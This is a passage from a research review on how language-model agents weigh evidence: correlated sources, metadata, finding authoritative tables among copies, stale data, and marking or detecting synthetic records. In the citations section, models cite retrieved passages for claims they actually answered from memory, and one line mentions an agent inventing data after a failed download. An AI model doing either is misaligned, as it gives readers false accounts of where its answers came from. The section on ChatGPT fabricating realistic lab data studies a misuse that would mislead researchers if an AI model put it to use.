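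Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap in medical evidence. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model receives the main report of a clinical trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of the same trial or a report of a separate trial, ARISE. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified ARISE as the independent study in all ten attempts. Yet when the researchers asked it to assess the evidence as a whole, it counted the later STRIVE analysis as independent confirmation in all five attempts. It made the same mistake in two other medical cases.

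GPT-5.5 recognised exact repeats and treated them as adding nothing in all 45 attempts. It failed when the second document had different authors, a different title and some new content, and the shared trial was its only link to the first.

In two further cases, the researchers gave the models trial identifiers and told them to combine reports from the same trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave credit to independent trials. The small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in every attempt, with or without the instruction. The finding for GPT-5.5 rests on a handful of medical cases, because repeated attempts on the same documents measure a model's consistency and don't show how it would do on other documents.

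Language models can also detect problems unrelated to provenance and still fail to act on them. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 models proposed answers from outside sources such as tools. In logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. In arithmetic problems, the models gave less weight to their own initial answer when a tool reported a different value than when a user stated it. An agent built on such a model might accept a wrong balance from a database tool more readily than the same balance from a customer.

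### Counting each source once

An obvious instruction for an agent is to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether this brings a model's answer closer to the exact probability. They generated 2,976 problems, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact, two sources and three reports from each source. Every report was correct 65% of the time. The correlation between reports from the same source varied from 0, where their errors were independent, to 1, where they were exact copies in substance. The prompt described this setup, so the model had the information it needed to calculate the right probability.

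Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at first and all six reports are "yes". Each independent report multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If all the errors are independent, the six reports together multiply the odds by about 41, and the probability of "yes" is 0.98. If each source's three reports are copies, there are only two pieces of evidence, and the probability is 0.78. Following an instruction to use one report from each source gives 0.78 in both cases, which is correct for copies but much too low for independent reports.

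Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 problems. With it, they followed the rule precisely, and their answers became less accurate whenever the reports contained independent information. At a correlation of 0, their mean squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.21 in the probability. At a correlation of 1, the instruction made no difference because the rule gives the correct answer, which the models already reached without it.

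Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, counting three copies as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction therefore reduced its mean squared error by 0.030 at a correlation of 1, but increased it by the same amount at a correlation of 0. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the initial probability and rarely followed the rule exactly, but at a correlation of 0 the instruction still moved its answers slightly closer to the right ones.

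These results explain why the same instruction can help in one experiment and do harm in another. Krishna and colleagues tested it where the model was overcounting, whereas Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had already weighted the reports correctly. Shao and colleagues also tried a more careful note, which said that a copy adds nothing but other reports from the same source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it did not help much either.

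The two strongest models did so well partly because the prompt gave them the exact error rates and correlation. In a follow-up, the researchers withheld most of these numbers and described the correlation only in words. Opus 5.5 then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because the models no longer had all the information needed for that answer. But real companies seldom know how strongly the errors in their records are correlated either.

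Any rule of this kind also needs a correct list of which records belong together. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested how wrong lists affect six openly available models. Software combined the records in each group before the model read them. Wrongly splitting one group into several shifted the models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points, even though the content stayed the same. Wrongly merging separate groups shifted them by 9 to 32 points in the other direction.

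### Metadata without instructions

Systems that retrieve documents for a model often attach metadata in the hope that the model will use it. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, measured what each kind of metadata contributes. They tested four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B) on six sets of questions, with five levels of structure and metadata. The first level was ordinary text. The second split the text into single facts in JSON, a structured data format, with the metadata fields left blank. The third added the dates between which each fact was valid, and the fourth added confidence scores and notes on conflicts. The fifth added provenance: the source's web address, the date of extraction and how many times someone had verified the fact.

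The table shows average results for the two GPT-4.1 models. TempLAMA contains questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a player belonged to in a given year. MuSiQue contains questions that require several steps of reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer.

| Level | TempLAMA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
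| Ordinary text (score) | 0.717 | 0.315 |
| Single facts in JSON (change) | −0.008 | −0.078 |
| Dates (change) | +0.220 | −0.013 |
| Confidence and conflicts (change) | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| Provenance (change) | −0.011 | +0.049 |

Dates gave by far the largest gain, because a TempLAMA question becomes a simple comparison once each fact has its dates. On TimeQA, where the model has to follow a sequence of events through a paragraph, scores were 0.045 lower with the same fields than with ordinary text.

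Provenance helped only on MuSiQue, and about 40% of that gain came from removing a distracting identifier field at the same step. The rest of the gain was smaller than the loss from splitting the text into JSON. The question sets tested dates, reasoning and fact-checking, but not the choice between an authoritative record and a misleading one, so they provide little evidence about whether provenance would help an agent choose between the three rows for C-17.

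The prompts named the metadata fields but did not say how to use them. This might partly explain why provenance helped so little, since a rule helped the larger Qwen models a lot. But when Zerhoudi and colleagues told models to use the confidence scores, the models did so correctly and their answers got worse. An instruction is useful only if the field it refers to helps to answer the question. For C-17's refund, that field is the one that shows whether a row came from the ledger.

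The best format also varies. When Zerhoudi and colleagues replaced JSON with Markdown, a lighter text format, the MuSiQue score with full metadata rose by 0.037. Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded more to Metales and colleagues' provenance table than to the same information in a sentence, while phi4 responded to neither. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's experiment, presenting the facts as a structured record instead of prose did not significantly change how much the Qwen models used the sources' track records. A company would therefore have to test a format on the model its agent uses.

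### Citations that did not drive the answer

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources, which would show readers the provenance of each claim if the citations were accurate. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the text it cited. After the model answered a question from retrieved passages, they took a value from its answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original value, which was no longer in the text, it had answered from memory.

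The test covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1 model. The share of claims that came from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama. The share also depended on how implausible the false value was. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the date was changed by two to five years and 17.6% when it was changed by more than a century.

The original values given in these answers were often true, and the researchers had deliberately made the passages false. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both values and objected that the source seemed mistaken. The problem was that in the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory still cited a passage, about the same share as for claims that came from the text.

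A common way to check a citation is to have a second model judge whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that this check did no better than chance at identifying claims a model had made from memory. In ordinary use, a model that answers from memory can also cite a passage that happens to agree with its answer, so the passage supports the claim even though the model didn't use it. If the refund agent saves a note that gives C-17's balance and cites the ledger, a matching ledger row shows that the balance is right, but not that the agent took it from there.

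## Experiments on whether data agents find the authoritative table

In the experiments on sources and reprints, the competing records were already in the model's prompt. An agent that works with a company's databases first has to find the records it needs among hundreds or thousands of tables, many of which are copies. Tang, whose team built OpenAI's data agent, calls finding the right table "the biggest problem with this agent" in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*.

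### Production, staging and test copies

*An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* tests this choice most directly. It presents Metadata Reasoner, a Google system that takes a question and a data catalogue and returns the tables needed to answer the question and no others. Another agent then writes the query.

The test collection is based on BIRD, a public benchmark that pairs questions with small databases and reference SQL queries. The team expanded five of these databases from a total of 45 tables to 814 by adding several kinds of derived table.

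| Added table | How the team made it | Correct choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Exact copy | Yes |
| Staging | Copy with 10% of the rows repeated, or about 5% of the values blanked | No |
| Test | Random 10% of the rows | No |
| Low-quality | Copy with broken links to other tables, blanked values, repeated rows or only 20% of the rows | No |
| Partition | Only the rows with a certain value, such as one district | If the question asks for those rows |

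Each added table had a description that gave its source table and how the two differed. Production, staging and test copies had descriptions such as "Clean PROD version" or "Dirty STG version", and their names ended in "_prod", "_stg" or "_test". Every method in the comparison had access to this information.

Metadata Reasoner first breaks the question into the things, quantities and dates it involves, and searches the catalogue for each. A language model has already compared similar tables and written descriptions that stress their differences. The agent then reads a longer summary of each candidate table, with its columns, typical values and share of missing values. If it is still unsure, it can use tools to count rows, look for a particular value, check whether two tables can be joined, or list related tables. Finally, it drops any table that the others make unnecessary.

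The team scored the selections with F1, which combines precision (the share of selected tables that are correct) and recall (the share of required tables that the agent selected). Across 758 questions, Metadata Reasoner with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, compared with 95.8% on the databases without the added tables. It never selected a staging, test or low-quality table.

A plain search for the ten most similar descriptions scored 30.0%. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a search that always returns ten tables must include wrong ones whenever the question needs fewer. Recall, the share of required tables found, is more informative. It was only 59.8%, because near-identical copies took up many of the ten places.

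The agent avoided every bad copy, but a simple filter on table names would have done the same, because the scoring software identified bad copies by name endings that the agent could also see. The result does show that an agent can act reliably on clear, truthful labels like these, which many of the models in the previous section failed to do. The paper also credits the tools that count rows and missing values, but the team never ran the BIRD test without the labels, so the tools' contribution is unknown.

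The team ran its other comparisons on KramaBench, a set of 104 tasks that use real data from fields such as astronomy and law. The data collections contain between 5 and about 1,500 tables each, but none of the labelled production, staging and test copies. The results in the table are for the better of two versions of Metadata Reasoner.

| Method on KramaBench | F1 |
|---|---|
| Search with re-ranking by a language model (Pneuma) | 45.1% |
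| Search by similarity | 50.8% |
| Fixed sequence of searches and checks | 66.3% |
| One prompt with up to 100 tables (DS-Guru) | 73.3% |
| Agent that explores the tables with SQL | 77.9% |
| Metadata Reasoner with search only | 82.3% |
| Metadata Reasoner with search and tools | 83.5% |
| Metadata Reasoner with search and summaries | 85.5% |
| Metadata Reasoner with search, summaries and tools | 88.6% |

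Summaries prepared in advance helped more than tools alone. Without them, the agent spent many steps checking columns by trial and error.

About half of the remaining shortfall came from tasks with more than one usable set of tables. For example, the legal collection has the same metropolitan-area reports both in one national table and in 52 state tables. Metadata Reasoner chose the national table, but the reference answer used the state tables, so the choice was scored as wrong. Four tasks of this kind made up 30% of the shortfall. Another six made up 21%, and in these the agent's tables differed from the reference but still answered the question.

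### A simulated retail chain with a thousand tables

SynthCorp creates copies more realistically, as by-products of simulated business events. The largest database that Zhang and colleagues generated, Retail-1000, belongs to a coffee chain that has bought a competitor. It has 1,004 base tables:

- 357 tables from the chain's own operational systems
- 346 feeds from suppliers and from the competitor's systems
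- 235 warehouse tables, including staging tables and summaries
- 66 frozen snapshots or sandbox copies, such as backups and analysts' private versions

Recurring reports add another 347 tables. For 68% of the 62 questions about Retail-1000, redundant copies exist alongside the authoritative tables.

The agents see a catalogue that can include lineage but may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues hide from them a separate log of every operation that created or changed a table, and use this log to check that the reference answers don't depend on a deprecated table or a frozen snapshot. In one check, the software adds rows to a frozen copy and runs the reference query again. If the answer changes, the query was wrongly reading the frozen copy.

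The table shows how often three models answered the Retail-1000 questions correctly.

| Information available | Gemma 4 26B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and column definitions | 22.0% | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Definitions and one retrieved document | 26.9% | 39.8% | 68.3% |
| Search tools for tables, documents and glossary | 34.9% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Direct access to the files | 23.7% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

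The large gains from documents and search suggest that the table definitions lacked much of what the agents needed. The documents contained rules, such as which sales to exclude from revenue, and some named the authoritative table.

These scores do not measure how often an agent chose the wrong copy. Many failures across SynthCorp's seven databases were only differences in format, including 56% of Opus's failed runs with direct file access. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of real mistake, including the use of a partial or stale table instead of the authoritative one. For example, an agent added up readings from a five-minute sensor table instead of using the daily table of visitor numbers. They do not report how many errors were of this kind.

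The results for a logistics company suggest that redundant copies are not always a serious obstacle, although the evidence is weak because there were only 19 questions. The company's database contains an invoice table frozen by an auditor on day 12 and a copy of the bank transactions that stopped updating on day 18. Redundant copies exist for 63% of the questions, yet Opus answered 82.5% correctly from the table definitions alone, close to its best result of 86.0%.

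One Retail-1000 question was how many customers had Bronze loyalty status on 21 August. On 26 August, the company reassigned customers to different levels and overwrote their old levels in the live table. The live table therefore gave 880, while a history table gave the correct figure of 826. Opus and DeepSeek both failed in all 12 of their runs. In two runs, the history table appeared in Opus's search results, but Opus did not query it.

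The first draft of the reference answer contained the same mistake, and reviewing agents corrected it only by consulting the hidden log. A rule such as "prefer the live table over snapshots" would have given the wrong answer here. A catalogue would need to record which table is authoritative for current status and which for past status.

### Copies that go out of date

A copy can also become wrong when its source changes. If C-17 receives the refund of 120 at noon, the warehouse still shows a balance of 120 until the nightly job runs, so an agent that reads it that afternoon could pay the refund again.

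*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) measures such errors in a simulated company that manages software licences. The simulator logs every change, so it can work out the right answer to a question at any date. The scoring software counts a wrong answer as a freshness error if it was right when the agent's data were last refreshed, and as a reasoning error otherwise.

In the normal setting, software refreshed the copied user status and licence assignments every day, prices every week and contract terms every 30 days. In the comparison, it never refreshed the copies. The table shows the number of freshness errors in 180 questions.

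| Setting | Copies first made 1 day earlier | Copies first made 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | 7 | 4 |
| No refresh | 7 | 45 |

After 28 days, overall accuracy was 65.0% with scheduled refresh and 36.7% without it. Of the 45 freshness errors, 20 involved prices, 15 user status and 10 licence assignments. Contract terms were 29 days old in both settings but led to no freshness errors because they rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how long data go without a refresh and how often the underlying facts change. They recommend basing refresh schedules on measured rates of change.

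The results also show that it matters which provenance information a system records. A counter of expired copies read zero both with scheduled refresh, because the software renewed every copy before it expired, and without it, because the software never checked for expiry. The time of the last refresh, recorded separately for each kind of data, revealed the difference.

In ChurnBench, fixed rules decided whether to read a copy or the original source, so the experiment does not test whether a model would notice an old date and look for fresher data. It used one model and one simulated company, and the researchers set some of the rates of change by judgement.

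### Columns that a company has retired

Even an up-to-date table may contain a column that people should no longer use. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested how agents handle this with WarehouseReliabilityBench, which has 400 tasks on two synthetic company databases. In some tasks, the company has renamed or deprecated the column that an obvious query would use. The agent has to find another way to calculate the figure or, if the data no longer support it, decline to answer.

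Lee's agent, QueryProof, uses a small model with 7 billion parameters to write SQL, but fixed rules determine whether the agent runs the query and returns the result. The rules use the catalogue and a semantic layer, a set of definitions of the company's business terms. They reject any query that uses a retired column.

In the final test, QueryProof correctly handled all eight tasks with changed columns, while four simpler systems handled none. One of the four used a 32-billion-parameter model but had no semantic layer. Another failed even though it could retrieve definitions from the semantic layer.

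Eight tasks are too few to estimate how reliable the rules would be elsewhere. Lee also wrote the databases, rules and answers alone, and discloses that phrases from the test questions had entered the agent's vocabulary during development. Lee removed the phrases before the final run, and they concerned a different category of question, but the test set was still not fully independent of the agent's design.

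### When nobody has declared which table is authoritative

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) excludes conflicting copies by design. It simulates a food-delivery company in New York, using 235 tables and about 7.5 billion rows. It has no deprecated tables that overlap with active ones, and its figures agree across tables. Three consultants with 14 to 31 years of experience in such systems called this the biggest difference from their customers' databases.

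The team kept the difference because otherwise some questions would have had no clear right answer. If an old table and an active one disagreed, the correct choice would depend on conventions nobody had written down. Documenting those conventions would have made the benchmark a test of whether agents could use the documentation, but the team wanted to test whether they could explore an unfamiliar database.

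A table's canonical status depends on such a convention, not on its values, as with the identical copies in Section 1. Someone therefore has to record that status where an agent can find it, such as in a catalogue.

The values can still suggest that something is wrong with a copy, but this evidence is often ambiguous. If one table has 1,000 rows and a similar one has 1,100, the larger table may contain duplicates, or the smaller one may be out of date. Lineage can show which table came from the other. OpenAI collects this kind of information, along with each table's owner, through a daily scan of the code behind important tables. But the original may not be the authoritative table, because a company may have designated a cleaned copy instead.

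An agent is more likely to find the right records when the question concerns an event that left traces in several places. One Argo-Bench task depended on who was a member of a discount programme when the company sent out an offer. After a declined card payment, members kept their benefits for seven days, but their contracts stayed open for weeks. Twenty-four of the failing runs relied on the contract dates. Only three runs succeeded, all by reconstructing membership from the billing history and checking it against orders that had received a member benefit. One of them had started with the contract dates, then found 1,057 orders that, by those dates, should have received a benefit but had not. This kind of check cannot show which of two identical tables a company has chosen as authoritative.

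Removing conflicting copies did not make Argo-Bench easy. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved only 34.8% of the 210 tasks.

### Clean benchmarks and real catalogues

These experiments show that agents and the software around them can use accurate metadata, but real catalogues can be incomplete, outdated or false. *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026) tested an incomplete catalogue by removing up to 75% of its descriptions and sample values. The share of relevant tables among the top five search results stayed at about 81%. However, most of the useful information in that catalogue was in table and column names, which the test left in place. According to the paper, the effect would probably be larger in catalogues with detailed descriptions. Names would also do little to distinguish look-alike tables such as OpenAI's.

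SynthCorp provides some evidence on outdated metadata, because 64% of its tasks involve a fact that also has a superseded version in a document or the glossary. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), which also simulates a company, instead requires every copied value to match its source, so agents never encounter a stale copy.

None of the five main papers reports a test with deliberately false labels, but the BIRD collection would suit one well. If researchers swapped the labels of a production table and its staging copy, an agent that relied only on labels would choose the damaged copy, while one that also checked the data might notice the blanked values or repeated rows.

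Fixed rules have the same weakness as a model that relies on its labels. QueryProof checks each query before it runs and each result afterwards, but both checks use the same catalogue and definitions, so an answer based on a wrong definition can pass both. On development tasks, 14 of the 86 answers that passed the checks were wrong, even with definitions written for the benchmark.

If the false label is on an exact copy of the authoritative table, checking the data does not help. An agent that follows the label will give correct answers until somebody updates the authoritative table but not the copy.

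## Marking synthetic records at the source and detecting unmarked ones

The test tables in the BIRD collection had names ending in "_test", so Metadata Reasoner could easily avoid them. Such a mark is easiest to add when someone creates the record. Several kinds of mark are widely used, although nobody designed them for AI agents.

### Source columns, test labels and reserved identifiers

Data vault modelling is a way of designing a data warehouse so that it keeps the full history of everything it receives. It requires every row to have a load date and a record source, which names the system that supplied the row. The loading software fills in both columns, and auditors use them to trace values. A data vault keeps bad data along with good, so it would store C-17's balances of 120 and 900 side by side and leave the choice between them to whoever builds the reports.

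An agent that reads the vault directly has to make that choice itself, which it can do if the 900 has a record source such as "refund-test". But a record source identifies only the system a row came from, so if the developer's script wrote its test row into the ledger database, both rows have "ledger" in that column. The agent also has to look in the right table. The vault's list of customer numbers records only which system loaded each number first, so C-17 would still have "ledger" there after a test script had added a false balance elsewhere. Companies also usually build simpler reporting tables from a vault, and these tables may omit the source column.

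FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has a security label for test data. The label is stored in a record's metadata and has the code HTEST, which means "test health data". It has no effect unless the receiving system has a rule for it, such as leaving HTEST records out of clinical searches. The label is also lost if a hospital converts its FHIR records into an ordinary table with columns for patient, date and result, unless somebody adds a column for it.

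Reserved identifiers make the mark part of the data, so a nightly job that copies the email address or card number also copies the mark. The internet's standards body has set aside the domain example.com and all names ending in ".test", so no real customer can have an email address there. Payment companies publish card numbers for testing, such as 4242 4242 4242 4242. This number passes the arithmetic check that catches typing errors, but the payment company accepts it only in test mode.

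The registries and payment companies enforce these reservations, but a company's own database does not, so an agent needs a rule that recognises them. The mark is lost if someone drops the column, replaces email addresses with random codes for privacy, or keeps only the last four digits of a card. Staff also sometimes type a placeholder address for a real customer who has no email, which makes a real record look synthetic. If the refund company had reserved a range of customer numbers for tests, its developer's script would have used a number that no customer could have, and a search for C-17 would not have returned the 900.

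A single label on a whole dataset can be too coarse. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, analysed 2.51 billion tokens (pieces of text) that a language-model pipeline produced from 167,034 patient narratives. Verbatim copies of the narratives made up 67.5% of the output. Text the model wrote made up less than a fifth, and most of that repeated the model's own earlier wording. An agent would reject a large amount of genuine clinical text if the whole collection were labelled "synthetic", and would accept the model's additions as well if it were labelled "clinical".

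### What marking law covers

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists China, the EU and the United States as requiring labels on generated content. These laws mainly concern media that people see, hear or read, and offer little protection for database records.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, as far as this is technically feasible. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market by that date more time, so their deadline depends on whether, and in what form, lawmakers adopted the proposal. A voluntary code of practice is meant to help providers comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined invisible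 watermarks with signed metadata, the best-known form of which is C2PA content credentials.

Article 50 doesn't mention tables or database rows. A patient summary written by a model is text, but it is unclear whether a column of generated account balances is. The marking duty falls on providers of AI systems, and the refund developer's script is ordinary software that follows fixed instructions, so the law would not require a mark on its output even if balances did count as text.

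China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require online services to add visible labels in many cases, and to put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as generated and names the service. A generated spreadsheet could carry such a label, but the label would be lost when the rows were imported into a database, because individual rows have no file metadata. The American law Liu and colleagues cite is a Californian state law, and its marking duty covers images, video and audio.

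### Watermarks in generated tables

A watermark for tabular data is a statistical pattern in the values themselves, so it needs no extra column. The pattern depends on a secret key, and only someone with the key can test for it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data*, describe a method called TAB-DRW, which works as follows:

1. The software rescales the columns so that, for example, ages and incomes have similar ranges.
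2. It applies a Fourier transform to each row, which re-expresses the row's values as a combination of waves. A complex number describes each wave, and the sign of its imaginary part can be plus or minus. A row with 11 columns has five signs that the software can set freely.
3. The key selects some of the columns. The software adds up each row's values in those columns and ranks the rows by this sum. A row's rank determines which sign each of its waves should have.
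4. Where a sign is wrong, the software flips it, but only for the weaker half of the waves, to limit the damage to the data. It then reverses the transform and rounds the results to valid values.

To test a table, the holder of the key repeats the first three steps and counts how many signs match. About half match by chance in an unmarked table, compared with about three quarters in a marked one, because the software has corrected half of the mismatches. A table with 1,000 rows and 11 columns has 5,000 signs. If it is unmarked, about 2,500 should match, with a standard deviation of about 35. If it is marked, about 3,750 should match, which is 35 standard deviations more. The number of standard deviations above the chance level is called the Z-score, and Zhao and colleagues treat a table as marked if its Z-score exceeds 6.

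The method uses ranks because small changes to the values rarely move a row far in the ranking, so most of the expected signs stay the same. Zhao and colleagues altered marked tables of 5,000 rows in ten ways. The table gives the range of average Z-scores across five datasets for four of these changes, with an earlier method, TabularMark, for comparison.

| Change to the marked table | TAB-DRW | TabularMark |
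|---|---|---|
| None | 30 to 85 | 17 to 24 |
| Deleting 10% of the rows | 28 to 81 | 14 to 22 |
| Rounding down to one significant digit | 30 to 53 | 3 to 14 |
| Replacing each value with one of about ten levels | 21 to 61 | 0 to 3 |
| Resampling rows to balance the categories | 28 to 69 | 5 to 21 |

TabularMark adds noise to selected cells in amounts drawn from a permitted set, and its detector recovers those amounts by using the original data. When each value was replaced with one of about ten levels, TabularMark's detection score fell below the threshold on every dataset, while TAB-DRW's stayed far above it. Under three stronger attacks, TAB-DRW needed at most 500 rows to detect every marked table while wrongly flagging one unmarked table in 1,000.

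These results are for whole tables, but an agent often sees only a few rows. With five signs, all five would match in about one in 32 unmarked rows and in only about a quarter of marked rows. Ranking a row also requires the rest of its table. So an agent that retrieves three rows for C-17 cannot test them for a watermark. Somebody would have to test the full tables beforehand and store the result as an ordinary label.

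Watermarking also changes the data. In three tables of 5,000 synthetic people, TAB-DRW changed the recorded gender of 26 to 33 people per table. That hardly matters in test data, but it would be a serious fault in a ledger, so a company couldn't safely use this method to mark its real records instead of its synthetic ones.

### Watermarks after resynthesis

Some watermarks are meant to identify who leaked a table. In *TableMark* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a data seller divides the rows into 256 groups by similarity and secretly pairs some of the groups. Each pair encodes one bit, depending on which group is larger. The seller generates a table for each buyer with a different sequence of 32 bits, and can later read the sequence from a suspicious copy. Changing or deleting a few rows seldom changes which group in a pair is larger. After changes to 5% of the data, the method still identified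 the right buyer out of 1,000 in at least 99% of trials.

When Xia and colleagues trained a new generator on the marked table and drew fresh rows from it, the method failed completely, as did the three others they tested. They do not consider this a serious gap, because this resynthesis made the data at least 30% worse by their measures, mainly the errors in counts and averages.

Results in *RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) give reason to doubt that the loss of quality from resynthesis would deter someone who wanted the data only to train a classifier. On a physics dataset, a classifier trained on the marked synthetic table scored 0.70 on real data. Training on a version resynthesized with either of two modern generators still gave a score of about 0.68.

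Che and colleagues designed RaMark to survive resynthesis. It makes one secret combination of columns rise and fall in a regular wave as another combination increases. A new generator that accurately imitates the relationships between columns will also reproduce the wave. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked table gets a higher score than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. After resynthesis, seven earlier methods had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60, while RaMark's were between 0.98 and 1.00 with two modern generators and between 0.79 and 0.82 with two weaker ones. RaMark works only on columns with continuous values, such as measurements, and was tested on only two datasets.

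Resynthesis can happen without an attacker. A team might train a generator on a shared table without knowing that the table was synthetic, and most watermarks would not survive in the generator's output.

A watermark can show that a table came from a particular generator, but a missing watermark does not show that the table is real. A developer who types a made-up value such as 900 into a script uses no generator, and an agent that invents data after a failed download will not add a watermark either.

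### Judging unmarked data by its content

When records are unmarked, a detector has to look for differences between synthetic and real data. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) explains why passing such a test is weak evidence that a dataset is real. A synthetic dataset can have the same averages, correlations and frequency patterns as real measurements and still violate the physical laws that real measurements obey. Many datasets fit any given list of statistics, but only a tiny fraction of them could have come from a physical measurement.

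Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, tried to use ChatGPT's data-analysis tool to produce convincing laboratory measurements of a transmon, a superconducting circuit used in quantum computers. The tool wrote programs based on textbook equations, and the researchers then asked it to add noise and sudden jumps like those in real devices. They ended up with four sets of measurements consistent with a single device, about as many as a paper on such a device would typically show.

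ChatGPT can also alter real data. In one test, it was told to add a peak to a measurement that had an ordinary explanation. Physicists might take the peak for a sign of Majorana modes, exotic states that could be useful for quantum computing. The peak occupied a strip only a few pixels wide, and every other value was genuine. A single label of "real" or "synthetic" doesn't describe such a file well, and a detector that averages over the whole file could easily miss the change. In another test, ChatGPT produced artificial noise with exactly the same frequency spectrum as recordings from a common laboratory amplifier, so a check that compared only the spectra would find no difference.

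ChatGPT had more trouble with long series of measurements. It lost track of earlier changes and could not reliably return to a previous version of a dataset. Frolov and Kravchenko therefore recommend that researchers share all their raw data, which for one experiment can mean thousands of files with timestamps, temperatures and instrument settings. They consider this more useful than statistical checks, AI detectors or watermarks. However, they didn't run any detectors on their data or ask other experts to pick out the fakes, so their study shows what a consumer tool can produce but not how often a careful reviewer would be fooled. The trouble with long series may also be temporary, because an agent that keeps its programs and settings in files could generate a long series from one consistent simulation.

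The same idea applies to business records. A real balance of 900 should result from payments, and each payment should appear in the bank's records. The test row has neither, so a search for C-17's payments would expose it even though the row looks normal. This check fails if the developer's script also creates matching payments, as a thorough test might.

### Detectors on unfamiliar tables

A general detector has to work on tables it has never seen, with different columns and subjects. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (Kindji, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors could learn to recognise synthetic rows within a limited set of tables but had difficulty with new tables.

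*Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (Kindji, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) presents a later, better detector from the same group. The detector reads each row as text, one column at a time, and ignores the order of the columns. The researchers added synthetic rows from four generators to 14 public tables, so that half of the rows in each table were synthetic. On tables outside its training data, the detector classified 66% of rows correctly, with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 52% and 0.60 for the previous best method.

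That is an improvement, but the detector would still get about one row in three wrong. When the researchers trained it on tables from one field, such as finance, and tested it on another, such as science, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Hiding the column names and adding noise to the training data raised the best result only to 0.55. Part of the problem was that the detector had learned to recognise particular tables. Before the researchers trained it to ignore such clues, a simple classifier could identify which table a row came from with 99% accuracy, using the detector's internal representation of the row.

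Asking a language model whether records are synthetic is not a reliable way to detect them. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) asked two models whether samples of tables were real or synthetic. On census data, LLaMA called most samples synthetic. Gemini did well when it saw only the table, but it did worse on data from two of the synthetic-data generators when it also saw statistics on how the values were distributed.

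Scientific tables contain words as well as numbers, which gives detectors another clue. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) argues that language models easily imitate the headings and method names in a results table but have more difficulty with the fine detail of measured numbers. Its detector therefore looks for numbers that are unusual given the text around them. A ledger row has almost no text, so this approach has little to compare the numbers with.

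### When synthetic records are rare

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms in a database where most records are real. Suppose 1% of a company's 100,000 records are synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of the synthetic records but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It would flag 950 synthetic records and 4,950 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
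| Real | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 flags, or 16%, are correct. An agent that ignored every flagged record would lose 4,950 real ones and still accept 50 synthetic ones. If half of the records were synthetic, as in Kindji and colleagues' tests, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Accuracy on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how useful a detector would be in a company's database. If a detector classified 66% of both real and synthetic records correctly, fewer than 2% of its flags in this database would be correct.

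For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector would have to catch 95% of the synthetic records while wrongly flagging only about one real record in 940. None of the detectors described here comes close to that on unfamiliar tables.

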